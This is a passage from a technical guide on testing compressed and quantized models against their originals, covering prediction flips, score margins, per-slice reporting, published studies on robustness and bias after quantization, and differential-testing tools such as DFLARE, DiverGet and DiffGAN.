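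Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the compressed model makes 40 new errors and 20 corrections on 10,000 images, accuracy falls by 0.2 points. The standard error of that difference is 0.08 points. If the two models had processed separate sets of 10,000 images, it would be about 0.31 points, too large to detect the loss. But an accuracy test can't establish that the changed predictions are harmless, because 300 new errors and 300 corrections leave accuracy unchanged, just as 30 and 30 do.

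The tester should also count flips on the clean images. If the flip rate is 0.6% there and 3% at dusk, low light accounts for the additional 2.4 points.

### How score margins predict flips

The gap between a model's two highest scores is called the margin, and flips are most common where it is small, as Hu and colleagues found. The flip rate therefore depends on how many inputs have small margins and on how far compression moves the scores. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives an approximation for small changes:

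flip rate ≈ (share of inputs per unit of margin, near zero) × (average size of the change) / 2

The division by 2 is there because only changes towards the runner-up can cause a flip, and these make up about half.

Suppose 10% of the camera's clean images have margins between 0 and 0.5, spread evenly. That is a share of 0.2 per unit of margin. If compression changes the margin by 0.1 on average, the predicted flip rate is 0.2 × 0.1 / 2, or 1%. At dusk, the original model is less certain, and 30% of images may have margins below 0.5. The same rounding errors then flip 3% of the answers. A perturbation can therefore reveal more flips even if it doesn't increase the rounding errors.

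Felicio tested this on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. Each decision is a model's choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). For the five text collections, the measured flip rates were between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted ones. About 1% of the original models' choices were exact ties, because the scores were stored with few bits. When compression is very mild, these ties can cause most of the flips, so the tester should record margins at full precision and check how the software breaks ties.

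*CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) provides similar evidence from images, though on a much smaller scale. It built a plant-health classifier and compared its INT8 version with the final file made from it for phones. Only 6 of 16,363 answers changed, all with a probability margin below 0.13. Two became wrong, three became right and one changed from one wrong class to another.

A flip from a wide margin is more suspicious, because ordinary rounding rarely moves scores that far. It may come from clipped values or a mistake in the conversion or preprocessing. It is also worth recording answers that stay the same while their lead over the strongest competitor shrinks. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls these "near misses". If compression cuts the camera's margin on a low-sun image from 2.0 to 0.3, slightly stronger glare could cause a flip.

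Some compression reports give only the average distance between the two models' output probabilities. The most useful distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the original gives "person" 0.55 and "no person" 0.45, and the compressed model gives 0.48 and 0.52, the total variation is 0.07. In Felicio's study, the flip rate (the share of answers that changed) was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. An average of 0.02 would therefore mean a flip rate of about 2%. The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence was less reliable for comparing reports on different models and texts. By that measure, the model with more flips looked like the closer match in 11% of comparisons, against 1% for total variation. It is unclear whether the same ratios hold for small image classifiers. A tester who can run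 both models is better off counting the flips, which takes no more work.

The flip rate alone doesn't show how much harm the flips do. Felicio compared two ways of pruning the same language model. Their flip rates on mathematical word problems were nearly equal, but one reduced accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. In generated text, a single flipped token can also change everything after it. Fan and colleagues found that after an original and a quantized model first chose different tokens, their predictions differed 2.8 to 3.9 times as much as when both had read the same text.

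### Reporting flips by slice

A table of flips should give the number of images in each slice and keep new errors and corrections separate. The 60 flips from the entrance camera might be distributed like this:

| Slice | Images | New errors | Corrections | Flip rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 8,400 | 9 | 16 | 0.3% | +0.08 points |
| Dusk | 1,500 | 13 | 13 | 1.7% | 0 |
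| Low sun | 100 | 8 | 1 | 9% | −7 points |
| All | 10,000 | 30 | 30 | 0.6% | 0 |

Low sun stands out, but the result rests on only nine flips. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 occurs by chance about 4% of the time, and testing three slices gives three chances to find one. With 50 slices, a tester could expect one or two such splits even if compression affected all conditions equally. The sensible next step is to collect or generate more low-sun images and repeat the comparison on them.

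### Crowd counting with 26 models

*CrowdCC* is the broadest of the recent comparisons of compressed and original models on damaged images. It covers 26 networks that count people in images, with 130,000 to 301 million parameters. The researchers tested each network on four datasets, with 2,432 test images in total, and applied 23 corruptions at three severity levels. They ran every network in 32-bit floating point, 16-bit floating point (FP16) and INT8. They did not retrain the INT8 versions, and set their quantization ranges using 100 to 690 clean training images per dataset.

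The researchers set the severity levels in four ways:

- For effects with a standard control, they varied that control. Low light, for instance, reduces the exposure to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of the original and adds sensor noise.
- For effects that depend on how large people appear, they used the typical distance between neighbouring heads. The strongest motion blur covers a quarter of this distance, which is 4.3 pixels in one dataset and 8.3 in another.
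- For rain and snow, they kept measures such as contrast and saturation within the range found in real photographs of such weather.
- They also reviewed examples to check that the labelled heads were still visible.

Sixteen of the corruptions leave the correct count unchanged. The other seven crop, warp or cover parts of the picture, so the researchers removed heads that were no longer visible from the labels and divided the error by the share of heads that remained. If cropping removes 25 of 100 people and the model is wrong by 6, the adjusted error is 6 / 0.75, or 8. This keeps a picture from seeming easier just because it contains fewer people.

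The main measure is relative degradation, the percentage by which the average counting error rises from clean to corrupted images. The researchers calculated it separately for each version of a model. The 26 models and four datasets gave 104 comparisons. Moving from 32 to 16 bits changed relative degradation by a median of 0.04 percentage points, so FP16 works as a control for the effect of a mild change in number format. Moving to INT8 produced a median absolute change of 1.91 points. Degradation fell in 60 comparisons and rose in 44, a split that could easily be due to chance. The changes were largest for out-of-focus distant objects and Gaussian noise, where both medians were about 6 points.

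A fall in relative degradation doesn't necessarily mean that INT8 made the model more robust. The results for a small network, ZIP-Pico, on one dataset show why:

| Version | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 76.0 | 85.0 | 12% |
| INT8 | 91.4 | 95.8 | 5% |

INT8 was worse on both clean and corrupted images. Relative degradation fell only because the clean error it is measured against rose more than the corrupted error did. In the published table of corrupted errors, INT8 was worse than 32-bit in 59 of the 104 comparisons, better in 43, and the same to one decimal place in 2. This slightly favours 32-bit, whereas the 60 decreases in relative degradation favoured INT8, but both results could be due to chance.

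Comparing the two versions only on clean images can also miss a large loss of accuracy. Quantization barely changed the error of the smallest network, MCNN, on the clean images of one dataset (18.3 people before, 18.2 after). On the corrupted images, its error rose from 41.9 to 52.4.

Quantization from 32 bits to INT8 also changed which model was best on corrupted images from two of the four datasets. In one, STEERER-HRNet's average error rose from 68.9 to 71.3 people, while that of another network, PET, fell from 70.8 to 69.9. In the other, CCTrans-Full had led STEERER-HRNet by only 0.2 at 32 bits, so its loss of first place matters less than the rise in its average error from 63.8 to 67.8. A team that chooses a model at 32 bits and quantizes it afterwards may therefore pick the wrong one.

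INT8 didn't always make the models faster. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for running models near the camera, it was slower than FP16 in 17 of the 104 measurements, and in 13 of those it also used more energy. MCNN ran at 0.72 times its FP16 speed. The slowdowns tended to occur in models whose compiled versions had more steps for converting data between formats, but the researchers didn't establish that these steps caused them.

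The researchers measured only speed and energy on the Jetson. They measured all the errors, on clean and corrupted images, on an A100, a large data-centre processor. The software compiled a separate version of each model for each machine, so the models' answers could differ on the Jetson. Each corrupted image had only one corruption, and all the corruptions were synthetic.

The results are average errors, which don't show flips. If one image's error rises by 10 people and another's falls by 10, the average stays the same. Flips also need a different definition when the output is a number of people, since a change from 212 to 213 rarely matters. A venue that must close its doors at 500 people could count the images for which the two models' estimates fall on different sides of that limit.

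### When compression appears to improve robustness

Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, report that compression often improves robustness. They compressed three image classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2), each in 15 ways, using quantization, pruning, weight clustering and combinations of them. They tested the 45 compressed models on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in 10 classes, and did the same for CIFAR-100. They measured mean corruption error, scaled so that each network's uncompressed original, rather than AlexNet, scores 100.

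On CIFAR-10, 31 of the 45 compressed models scored 100 or less, so they did no worse than their originals. The best and worst models were both ResNet-50s, with scores of 76.7 and 201.7. The worst made about twice as many errors on corrupted images as its original.

Many of the compressed models had an advantage that the originals did not. Pruning and clustering include further training, known as fine-tuning, to recover lost accuracy. So does quantization-aware training, in which the network practises with simulated rounding. Converting a finished model to INT8 involves no training at all. Rearranging the published averages for CIFAR-10 separates the two kinds of step:

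| Steps before conversion | Corruption error before INT8 | Corruption error after INT8 | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 100 | 105.5 | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Pruning | 88.0 | 94.0 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Clustering | 89.6 | 94.4 | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning and clustering | 88.9 | 92.1 | 87.9% | 87.4% |
| Quantization-aware training (QAT) | 88.1 | 141.8 | 88.3% | 73.5% |
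| Clustering and QAT | 89.9 | 89.7 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Pruning and QAT | 88.9 | 88.8 | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Pruning, clustering and QAT | 92.2 | 92.1 | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Every method with extra training lowered the corruption error and raised clean accuracy. Converting the models to INT8 then increased the corruption error or left it almost unchanged. On CIFAR-100, converting the original models without retraining increased the corruption error for all three networks.

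Extra fine-tuning therefore seems to explain most of the gains better than compression does. The best ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 88% to 92.7%, which cut its clean errors to about 61% of the original number, while its errors on corrupted images fell only to 76.7% of the original number. This fits the fine-tuning explanation, because the model improved in general without becoming especially robust to corruption. Da Silva and colleagues report no control in which they fine-tuned the uncompressed originals for the same number of steps, which they would need to settle the question. Pruning may also help by discouraging the network from memorising its training images, and the same control would reveal this.

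The 8-bit numbers probably didn't cause the jump from 88.1 to 141.8 for quantization-aware training, because the other three methods that used such training lost nothing in the same conversion. A fault in that conversion path is more likely, though the paper doesn't investigate it. Clean accuracy fell by almost 15 points at the same step, so an ordinary test of the converted file would have caught this failure.

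### Rare classes in a plant-health model

Researchers have been concerned since at least 2019 that compression harms rare cases most. That year, as Felicio notes, Hooker and colleagues asked which examples a model stops getting right after it is compressed. Ahmed and Abbas's plant-health classifier is a useful recent case because they measured each stage separately. Their dataset has 120 classes, and the largest has about 152 times as many images as the smallest. They trained a large network, used it to help train a smaller one, converted the smaller one to INT8 and packaged it as a file for phones. Besides accuracy, they report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes and so gives a class with 4 test images as much weight as one with 600.

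| Stage | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 98.51% | 96.87% | |
| Small network, floating point | 98.46% | 96.27% | −0.60 points |
| Small network, INT8 | 98.45% | 96.25% | −0.02 points |
| Final file | 98.46% | 96.23% | −0.02 points |

About 93% of the loss in macro-F1 came from switching to a smaller network. The INT8 version disagreed with the floating-point version on about 8 of the 16,363 test images. Someone who compared only the large network with the INT8 version could have blamed quantization for the whole loss.

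That overall comparison is also a real example of accuracy hiding flips. The large network and the final file gave different answers on 240 images. Only the large network was right on 105 of them, only the final file was right on 97, and on the other 38 they gave different wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 0.05 points, and McNemar's test showed no clear difference.

The loss was mainly in the rarer classes. The 17 classes with fewer than 100 training images lost 2.6 points of F1 on average, and the 12 classes with 100 to 199 lost 2.8. Classes with more images hardly changed. These figures combine all the stages, but quantization probably explains only a small part of them, because it changed few answers and had little effect on macro-F1. The architecture and the training method changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Each network also had only one training run, and another run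 might have hurt different classes.

Some of the losses in individual classes are measured on very few images. The F1 score for diseased banana fruit fell from 0.78 to 0.60, but the test set has only 11 such images. Grouping all classes with "fruit" in their name gives firmer evidence. Average recall (the share of each class's images that the model identifies) fell by 7.0 points for this group, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 12.4. However, Ahmed and Abbas chose the group after looking at the errors, so they treat the result as a hypothesis to test on new data.

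The small effect of quantization may also depend on the method. The chosen version calculates the range of each layer's values while the model runs, which reduces clipping. When Ahmed and Abbas instead fixed the ranges in advance from sample images, flips on the 16,368 validation images rose from about 10 to about 50. Both versions had an accuracy above 98.4%, so the difference is obvious only in the paired comparison.

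### Common and rare facts in language models

Language models can show the opposite pattern. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, far too large for a microcontroller. They asked the models questions about popular, moderately popular and obscure subjects and measured retention, the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original's.

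On PopQA, one of the two question sets, the compressed models usually retained a larger share of the original accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones. The gap was small for 4-bit quantization, where the share retained for each group was within 5.3 points of the overall figure. It was much larger for a form of pruning that removes a fixed number of weights from each small block, where the share retained was 23 to 40 points above the overall figure for obscure subjects and 4 to 14 points below it for popular ones. On the other question set, the order of the groups was less consistent.

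Retention is the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original's, so it may not reflect how many answers were lost. If accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on popular subjects and from 10% to 9% on obscure ones, retention is 80% for the popular subjects and 90% for the obscure ones. Accuracy fell proportionally more on the popular subjects, but the compressed model still answers far more questions about them correctly. Retention also counts questions that only the compressed model answers correctly. When the original model answered few questions correctly, a handful of lucky answers can raise retention considerably.

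These results don't contradict the plant-health study. A rare class in a classifier has few training images, whereas an obscure fact is one the original language model often got wrong. The two studies also measure performance loss differently, and most of the loss in the plant-health model came from changing the network. Together they don't support a general rule that quantization harms rare cases most, so a developer has to measure performance on the slices that matter for the product.

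Wu and colleagues also found many flips under mild compression. With settings such as 4-bit quantization or removing 5% of the layers, between 22% and 35% of the previously correct PopQA answers became wrong, although the usual overall measures suggested little damage. The compressed models often gave these new errors a confidence of around 0.4 to 0.6, even after the researchers adjusted the confidence scores to match observed accuracy. A product that hides only answers with very low confidence would still show many of these errors.

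### Bias that moves between groups

Flips can also cancel out between groups of people. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 10 language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 tests of social bias. It looked for answers that changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse. On one test, 21% of answers flipped in cases where the overall bias score did not change significantly.

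The answers in that test are free text, and another language model judged whether each one was harmful. When Hua and colleagues checked this judge on other free-text tests, its ratings often showed changes in bias that weren't there. The 13% and 14% figures from two multiple-choice tests are more reliable because they don't depend on the judge.

Margins help explain these flips too. When the original model was very uncertain, 10% to 20% of answers flipped on most tests, compared with less than 2% when it was confident. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers flipped. This suggests that uncertainty helps cause the flips, though the training may have changed other things as well. With 8-bit weights, about 2% of the overall bias scores changed significantly, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently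 more stable.

Averages over many models hid much larger changes in individual ones. Across all the quantized models, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1% and those about men rose by 1.6%. In the quantized versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% and those about men rose by 7%. The largest changes, a fall of 14.1% for short people and a rise of 18.6% for men, occurred in two different models, although the paper's introduction attributes both to one model.

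Wu and colleagues report even larger changes for single groups. After pruning, one model's preference for the stereotypical answer fell by 53 points for secretaries, with a 95% interval from 14 to 78, while the overall score fell by only 2 points. For people with Down's syndrome, another model's preference rose by 37.5 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 17 to a rise of 74. The test has too few questions about this group to show whether compression made the model more or less biased.

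## Searching for inputs on which the two models disagree

Comparing the two models on a fixed set of images reveals only the flips in that set. A search can produce more by starting from an image on which the models agree, called the seed, and changing it step by step until they disagree. The resulting image is called a triggering input. The general method is known in software testing as differential testing, where testers run two programs that should behave alike on the same input and look for differences.

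### The original model as the reference

A search can check thousands of altered images without new labels because it uses the original model's answer as the expected one. A label is needed only to decide which model is wrong, and the seed image's label usually still applies if the changes are mild.

Differential testing misses every error that the two models share. If neither model detects a person against the low sun, they agree, so the search doesn't flag the image. The method therefore can't replace the labelled tests in earlier sections.

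### Why an integer model gives the search no direction

With a floating-point network, a search can follow the gradient towards an input that changes the network's answer. Rounding values to integers removes most of this guidance. With a step of 0.1, all values between 3.05 and 3.15 become the integer 31. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the value in that range, so the output stays the same and the slope is zero. At 3.15, the output jumps to 32 and the slope is undefined. Software libraries may also be unable to calculate a gradient for integers. Tian and colleagues show that PyTorch gives 12 as the gradient of x³ at x = 2 when the 2 is a floating-point number, but returns an error when it is an integer.

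Estimating the gradient from many small changes has the same problem. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which such an attack cut a floating-point classifier's accuracy from 88.3% to 24.7% but left the INT8 version at 87.5%. The INT8 model was not necessarily more robust, because the accuracy of a similar INT8 model fell from 85.3% to 38.0% when Huckelberry and colleagues calculated the changes on a floating-point stand-in instead.

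A tester usually has the original model and can calculate its gradient. But using that gradient to find an input that changes the original's answer tends to change the compressed model's answer too. Most of the tools below therefore search for disagreements by trial and error, guided by the models' outputs.

### How DFLARE searches

Tian and colleagues released DFLARE in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2023. It works as follows:

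1. The tester supplies a seed on which both models agree. The program picks one of six mutations at random: random pixel changes, two kinds of noise or three kinds of blur.
2. It applies the mutation to the best image so far, which at the start is the seed.
3. It runs both models on the result. If their answers differ, it returns the image and stops.
4. If they agree, it scores the image and keeps it as the new best if the score is at least as high as the old one.
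5. It chooses the next mutation and goes back to step 2, until it reaches a time limit (180 seconds in the main experiments).

The score is

H = |p − p′| / 0.001 + O

Here p and p′ are the probabilities that the original and compressed models give to their shared answer. O is 1 if the two models' output probabilities are unlike any seen earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise. If the original gives "person" 0.90 and the compressed model gives it 0.88, the gap of 0.02 scores 20. If a blur changes the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.80, the gap of 0.05 scores 50, and the search continues from the blurred image. O adds at most 1, so it affects the choice only when two gaps differ by less than 0.001.

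To choose the next mutation, DFLARE ranks all six by how often each has raised the score when used. It then proposes one at random and accepts it with probability

(1 − 1/6)^(new rank − old rank)

or with certainty if the new mutation ranks higher. If it rejects the proposal, it draws again. The rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample good options often without abandoning poor ones. Here it favours the good ones only weakly. Even a move from the best mutation to the worst has a (5/6)^5, or 40%, chance of acceptance.

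That may be why this part of DFLARE contributes little. When Tian and colleagues chose mutations at random, the search took only 5% more queries on average. Removing the bonus for unseen outputs increased the number of queries 55-fold on average and reduced the success rate from 100% to 83%. The increase was largest for handwritten digits, which took 63 to 193 times as many queries, while small colour photographs usually took less than twice as many. A digit classifier is often almost certain of its answer, so most mutations probably leave the gap near zero, with nothing to guide the search once the bonus is removed.

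### Twenty-five queries instead of thousands

Tian and colleagues tested DFLARE on 21 pairs of original and compressed image classifiers, with 500 seeds for each pair. They compared it with DiffChaser, a 2019 tool that keeps a pool of altered images and combines them in each round. DiffChaser favours images for which one model's highest probabilities are close together. This moves the search towards a decision boundary, but doesn't measure whether the two models' outputs are becoming more different.

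| | DFLARE | DiffChaser |
|---|---|---|
| Average queries per triggering input | 24.99 | 3,642.50 |
| Average time on a server | 0.52 seconds | 52.23 seconds |
| Time at 0.2 seconds per query | 5 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Success rate, digits and small photographs | 100% | 74% to 99.9% |
| Success rate, larger photographs | 100% | 12% to 21% |

Tian and colleagues count one query each time they give an image to both models. If the original model runs on a fast computer, the device only has to run the compressed model, and 0.2 seconds per query is a fair estimate. Measurements by Huckelberry and colleagues imply 0.16 seconds per query for person detection on the slowest of their three boards. At 0.2 seconds per query, DFLARE would need about 42 minutes for all 500 seeds and DiffChaser about four days.

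The developers of a competing tool produced the DiffChaser figures, although they used DiffChaser's published code and default settings. The server times also need caution. The main results give an average of 0.47 seconds for a quantized version of PlainNet-20, a 20-layer classifier. In a separate experiment with a 15-second limit, DFLARE succeeded on only 77% of images for the same pair of models. If the other 23% took longer than 15 seconds, the average should have been at least 3.5 seconds. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

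For three of Tian and colleagues' model pairs, the few flips in the ordinary test set give a simple baseline. If 9 of 10,000 test images are flips, running the images in random order takes about 1,111 queries per flip.

| Model | Flips in 10,000 test images | Test images per flip | DFLARE queries | DiffChaser queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, digits | 9 (0.09%) | 1,111 | 84 | 5,812 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 5 (0.05%) | 2,000 | 117 | 6,041 |
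| ResNet-20, photographs | 62 (0.62%) | 161 | 30 | 2,324 |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts because the paper misprints the first as 0.05%. It also gives 23 flips among LeNet-5's 60,000 training images as 0.38% instead of 0.038%.

DFLARE found flips 5 to 17 times as efficiently as working through the test set, while DiffChaser was less efficient than the test set for all three pairs. A search still has an advantage once the test set runs out, because the test set contains only five flips for LeNet-5 and a search can try to make one from every seed. But flips in the test set are unaltered images with labels, so a tester should collect them before searching.

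DFLARE's score also requires the output probabilities. Huckelberry and colleagues note that small devices rarely provide these and often output only the answer. A developer who controls the software can add the probabilities to the output. Otherwise the search has to use a copy of the compressed model on another computer.

### Speech recognition

Tian and colleagues adapted DFLARE to speech recognition by changing the mutations and the definition of a flip. They used two versions of Mozilla's DeepSpeech and 500 recordings of people reading aloud. The mutations stretched a recording, shifted it in time, or changed its pitch or volume. Any difference between the two transcripts counted as a flip. In one example, "assumed" became "summed".

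DFLARE succeeded on every recording, with averages of 5.9 and 8.4 queries for the two versions. DiffChaser needed about 220 and failed on around 4.5% of recordings. Speech models have 20 chances to disagree on a 20-word sentence, while image classifiers have one chance per image, so the low counts don't necessarily mean that compression harms speech models more. A developer of a voice-controlled device should count only the differences that change the command.

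For object detectors, the tester similarly has to decide how much a box can move or change in size before the difference counts as a flip.

### DREPAIR and the cost of new flips

Tian and colleagues also used the triggering inputs to build DREPAIR, a small network that runs after the compressed model and uses its output probabilities to estimate the answer the original would have given. DREPAIR doesn't change the compressed model, so it works even when that model can't be retrained.

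For each pair of models, DREPAIR was trained on 400 seeds and the 400 triggering inputs made from them, then tested on 100 of each. In the best case, a pruned digit classifier, it repaired 48.48% of the triggering inputs and caused no new disagreements. Across all 21 pairs, it repaired 32.7% of the triggering inputs on average but changed the answer on 4.2% of the seeds, where the models had previously agreed.

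Half of the test images were triggering inputs, which makes the repair look much more useful than it would be in practice. For the quantized ResNet-20 above, DREPAIR repaired 15.04% of triggering inputs and caused new flips on 0.52% of seeds. At those rates, it would repair about 9 of the 62 flips in the ordinary test set and cause about 52 new ones among the other 9,938 images, raising the total to about 105.

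Hu and colleagues found that retraining on flips can have the same side effect. On six models repaired with DREPAIR, DFLARE still succeeded with every seed, though it needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries. Tian and colleagues could not get DREPAIR to work reasonably well for speech.

### Searching over plausible distortions

DFLARE mutates an image repeatedly without limiting the total change, so the result may not resemble anything a camera would record. Tian and colleagues argue that their mutations imitate real conditions, for example that random pixel changes resemble dirt on the lens. The argument is reasonable for one mild mutation, but less so for a long series of noise and blur on the same image.

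In *DiverGet*, Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022) search over the settings of realistic distortions. They tested the method on hyperspectral images, which record a scene in 100 or more narrow bands of wavelength and are useful for classifying land from the air. Two specialists helped choose eight distortions, such as missing lines, lost bands, noise and rotation. The search represents each test as a list of numbers specifying which distortions are active, where they apply and how strong they are. It keeps only images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 dB compared with the original.

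DiverGet uses either a genetic algorithm or particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves through the possible settings towards the best ones found so far. Its main score measures the difference between the two models' full sets of output probabilities. Each search tried 250 distorted versions of a small patch of the image:

| Search | Patches with at least one flip |
|---|---|
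| DiverGet, particle swarm | 41% |
| DiverGet, genetic algorithm | 27% |
| DiffChaser | 11% |

The budget partly explains DiffChaser's poor result, since it needed thousands of queries in Tian and colleagues' tests. But DiffChaser was faster on one of the two network designs, where it reached its first flip in an average of 7 seconds, compared with 36 for the particle swarm.

Haj Yahmed and colleagues also compared DiverGet with random settings. For one network, 24% of DiverGet's images were valid flips, against 1.1% of the random ones. But 76% of DiverGet's images passed the quality check, against only 3.8% of the random ones. Among the images that passed, about 32% of DiverGet's and 29% of the random ones were flips. Across all eight pairs of models, DiverGet's advantage ranged from about 1.1 to 8 times among valid images, compared with 22 times or more among all images. Choosing sensible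 ranges for the settings may therefore achieve much of the gain without an elaborate search.

Their results also complicate the advice to use quantization-aware training. On images of farmland, 18% of the distorted versions caused flips in models with this training, compared with 8% in models quantized after training. On a city scene, the shares were nearly equal. Hu and colleagues had found that quantization-aware training reduced flips the most, including on altered images. The two studies used different data and counted flips differently, so a developer should test both kinds of model with the distortions expected at the site.

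The 20 dB limit is specific to this kind of image. For the entrance camera, limits in physical units would be easier to justify. DiverGet's lists of settings are useful here because they record which distortions caused each flip, whereas a finished image from DFLARE doesn't show how it was made.

### Searching an image generator

*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) replaces the seed with the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. DiffGAN starts with 100 lists of 100 numbers each and changes them with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm favours images that are unlike the flips already found and images on which the models' probabilities are far apart, with an extra point if their answers differ. At the end, DiffGAN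 removes images that the discriminator rejects or that differ too much from the nearest real image.

In the same amount of time, DiffGAN found on average four times as many triggering inputs as DRfuzz, an earlier tool for comparing versions of a model. Aghababaeyan and colleagues left DFLARE out of the main comparison because it stops at one triggering input per seed, and running it repeatedly on the same seed gave very similar images. Tian and colleagues had reported that almost all of DFLARE's triggering inputs were unique, but they counted two images as duplicates only if every pixel matched.

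DiffGAN's results may not carry over to compressed models. It was tested on eight pairs of separately trained networks whose accuracy differed by 0.24 to 3.68 percentage points. A model and its INT8 version usually agree more closely, so inputs on which they disagree would probably be harder to find.

| Tool | What it searches over | Appearance of the images |
|---|---|---|
| DiffChaser | A pool of altered images | Seeds with added noise or blur |
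| DFLARE | A series of changes to one image | Seeds with noise and blur that can build up |
| DiverGet | Settings of chosen distortions | Real images with plausible sensor faults |
| DiffGAN | The numbers that control a generator | New images similar to the test set |

DiffGAN is not the best source of rare conditions, although its images may look the most natural. Its generator learns from the test set, so it is unlikely to produce images with low sun if the test set contains none. The final filter could also remove an unusual but valid scene because it doesn't look enough like a real image. DiffGAN doesn't start from a labelled seed image, so its images inherit no label, and a person has to label each one on which the models disagree.

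All four tools appeared between 2019 and 2024, and most of their tests used image classifiers that were small or already several years old. Their query counts are useful for comparing methods, but not for predicting how many queries a search would need on a current detector or language model.

### Worst-case changes and ordinary noise

An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen to make one model give a wrong answer, and is often too small for a person to notice. It shows how the model responds to the worst change within some limit, which matters if somebody may try to fool the device. It gives little information about how often the model would fail by chance.

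A simplified model shows how much more a worst-case change can do than random noise. The entrance camera's input has 96 × 96, or 9,216, pixels. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results, and that "person" leads by 5 points. Changing every pixel by one brightness level in the worst direction moves the total by 9,216 × 0.01, or 92 points, far more than the 5-point lead. If each pixel instead goes up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out. Their total has a standard deviation of sqrt(9,216) × 0.01, or 0.96 points, so a loss of 5 points, or 5.2 standard deviations, would happen in about one in 10 million images. Real networks are more complicated, but worst-case changes still have a larger effect because the changes to thousands of pixels push the output in the same direction instead of mostly canceling out.

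Adversarial perturbations are also an inefficient way to find flips, because a change that fools the original model usually fools a close copy of it too. Tian and colleagues used two standard methods to make adversarial images of digits and tested them on three compressed models. On average, the compressed model and the original disagreed on only 18.6 of 10,000 images.

### When every seed leads to a flip

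DFLARE's perfect success rate is also the main argument against this kind of search. Compression shifts the decision boundary, and the two models disagree on the thin strip of inputs between its old and new positions. With enough small steps in any direction, a search can probably reach that strip from almost any image. If every seed leads to a flip for every compressed model, finding a flip doesn't help tell a good compressed model from a bad one.

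Tian and colleagues suggest comparing how much effort the search takes instead. They changed between 10% and 50% of the weights in three networks, altering each weight by 10%, and found that the search needed fewer queries as they changed more weights. The correlations were about −0.97, although each rests on only five points. They then made 13 versions of an image classifier by pruning a different layer in each. Accuracy ranged only from 86.24% to 86.37%, but flips were much harder to find in versions with a pruned layer near the output, so they recommend choosing one of those versions.

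This is a sensible way to choose between models with equal accuracy. However, the number of queries depends on the search as well as the model, and the experiments don't show that a model with a higher query count has fewer flips in use.

A better reply to the objection is to restrict the mutations to realistic ranges and record how far the search had to go. With DiverGet's limits and budget, the share of patches that led to a flip no longer reached 100%. For the particle swarm, it ranged from 14% to 71% across the eight pairs, enough variation to compare the pairs.

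For the entrance camera, the tester could allow only reductions in light, with the sensor noise that accompanies them, and camera shake of up to 0.001 radians. The search would begin with the mildest range and move to a wider one only for seeds that had not yet flipped. The results for 500 seeds and two INT8 versions might look like this:

| Lowest light allowed | Seeds that flip, version A | Seeds that flip, version B |
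|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2% | 2% |
| 1/4 | 4% | 9% |
| 1/8 | 9% | 31% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

Version A is clearly preferable at dusk, although the unlimited search doesn't distinguish the two. The comparison is fair only if both versions get the same seeds, mutations and number of queries. Running the same search on the original and its 16-bit version is a useful control, because converting to 16 bits normally has very little effect. If 8% of those seeds also flip at one eighth of the light in this control, version A's 9% is no cause for concern.

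These percentages are the share of seeds for which at least one of the many settings tried caused a flip, not the rate at which a single setting causes flips. If each setting had a 1% chance of causing a flip, independently of the others, 100 tries would find at least one flip for 63% of the seeds.

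## Running the tests within the limits of the device

Running all 216 settings of three perturbations on 500 images takes 108,000 queries, or six hours on the entrance camera at 0.2 seconds per query. On the slower of Yadav's two microcontrollers, at 1.8 seconds per image, it would take 54 hours. A workstation can finish in minutes, but it doesn't run quite the same program as the device, so the tester has to decide which tests can run on the workstation and which need the device.

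### From the workstation to the device

A model takes several forms on its way into a product, and the tester can run each one. Later forms are usually slower to test but closer to what the customer receives.

| Where the test runs | What it shows | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Original floating-point model on a workstation | Failures that compression didn't cause | Rounding and clipping |
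| Simulated quantization on a workstation | Rounding and clipping, imitated in floating-point arithmetic | Conversion errors and the exact rounding of integer software |
| Integer model in a workstation's interpreter | Errors in the converted model file | The device's own routines and preprocessing code |
| Emulator | Errors in the program compiled for the device | Accelerators, timing and heat |
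| Deployed artifact on the device, with stored images | Effects of the real chip, runtime and accelerator | The lens, the sensor and the camera's image processing |
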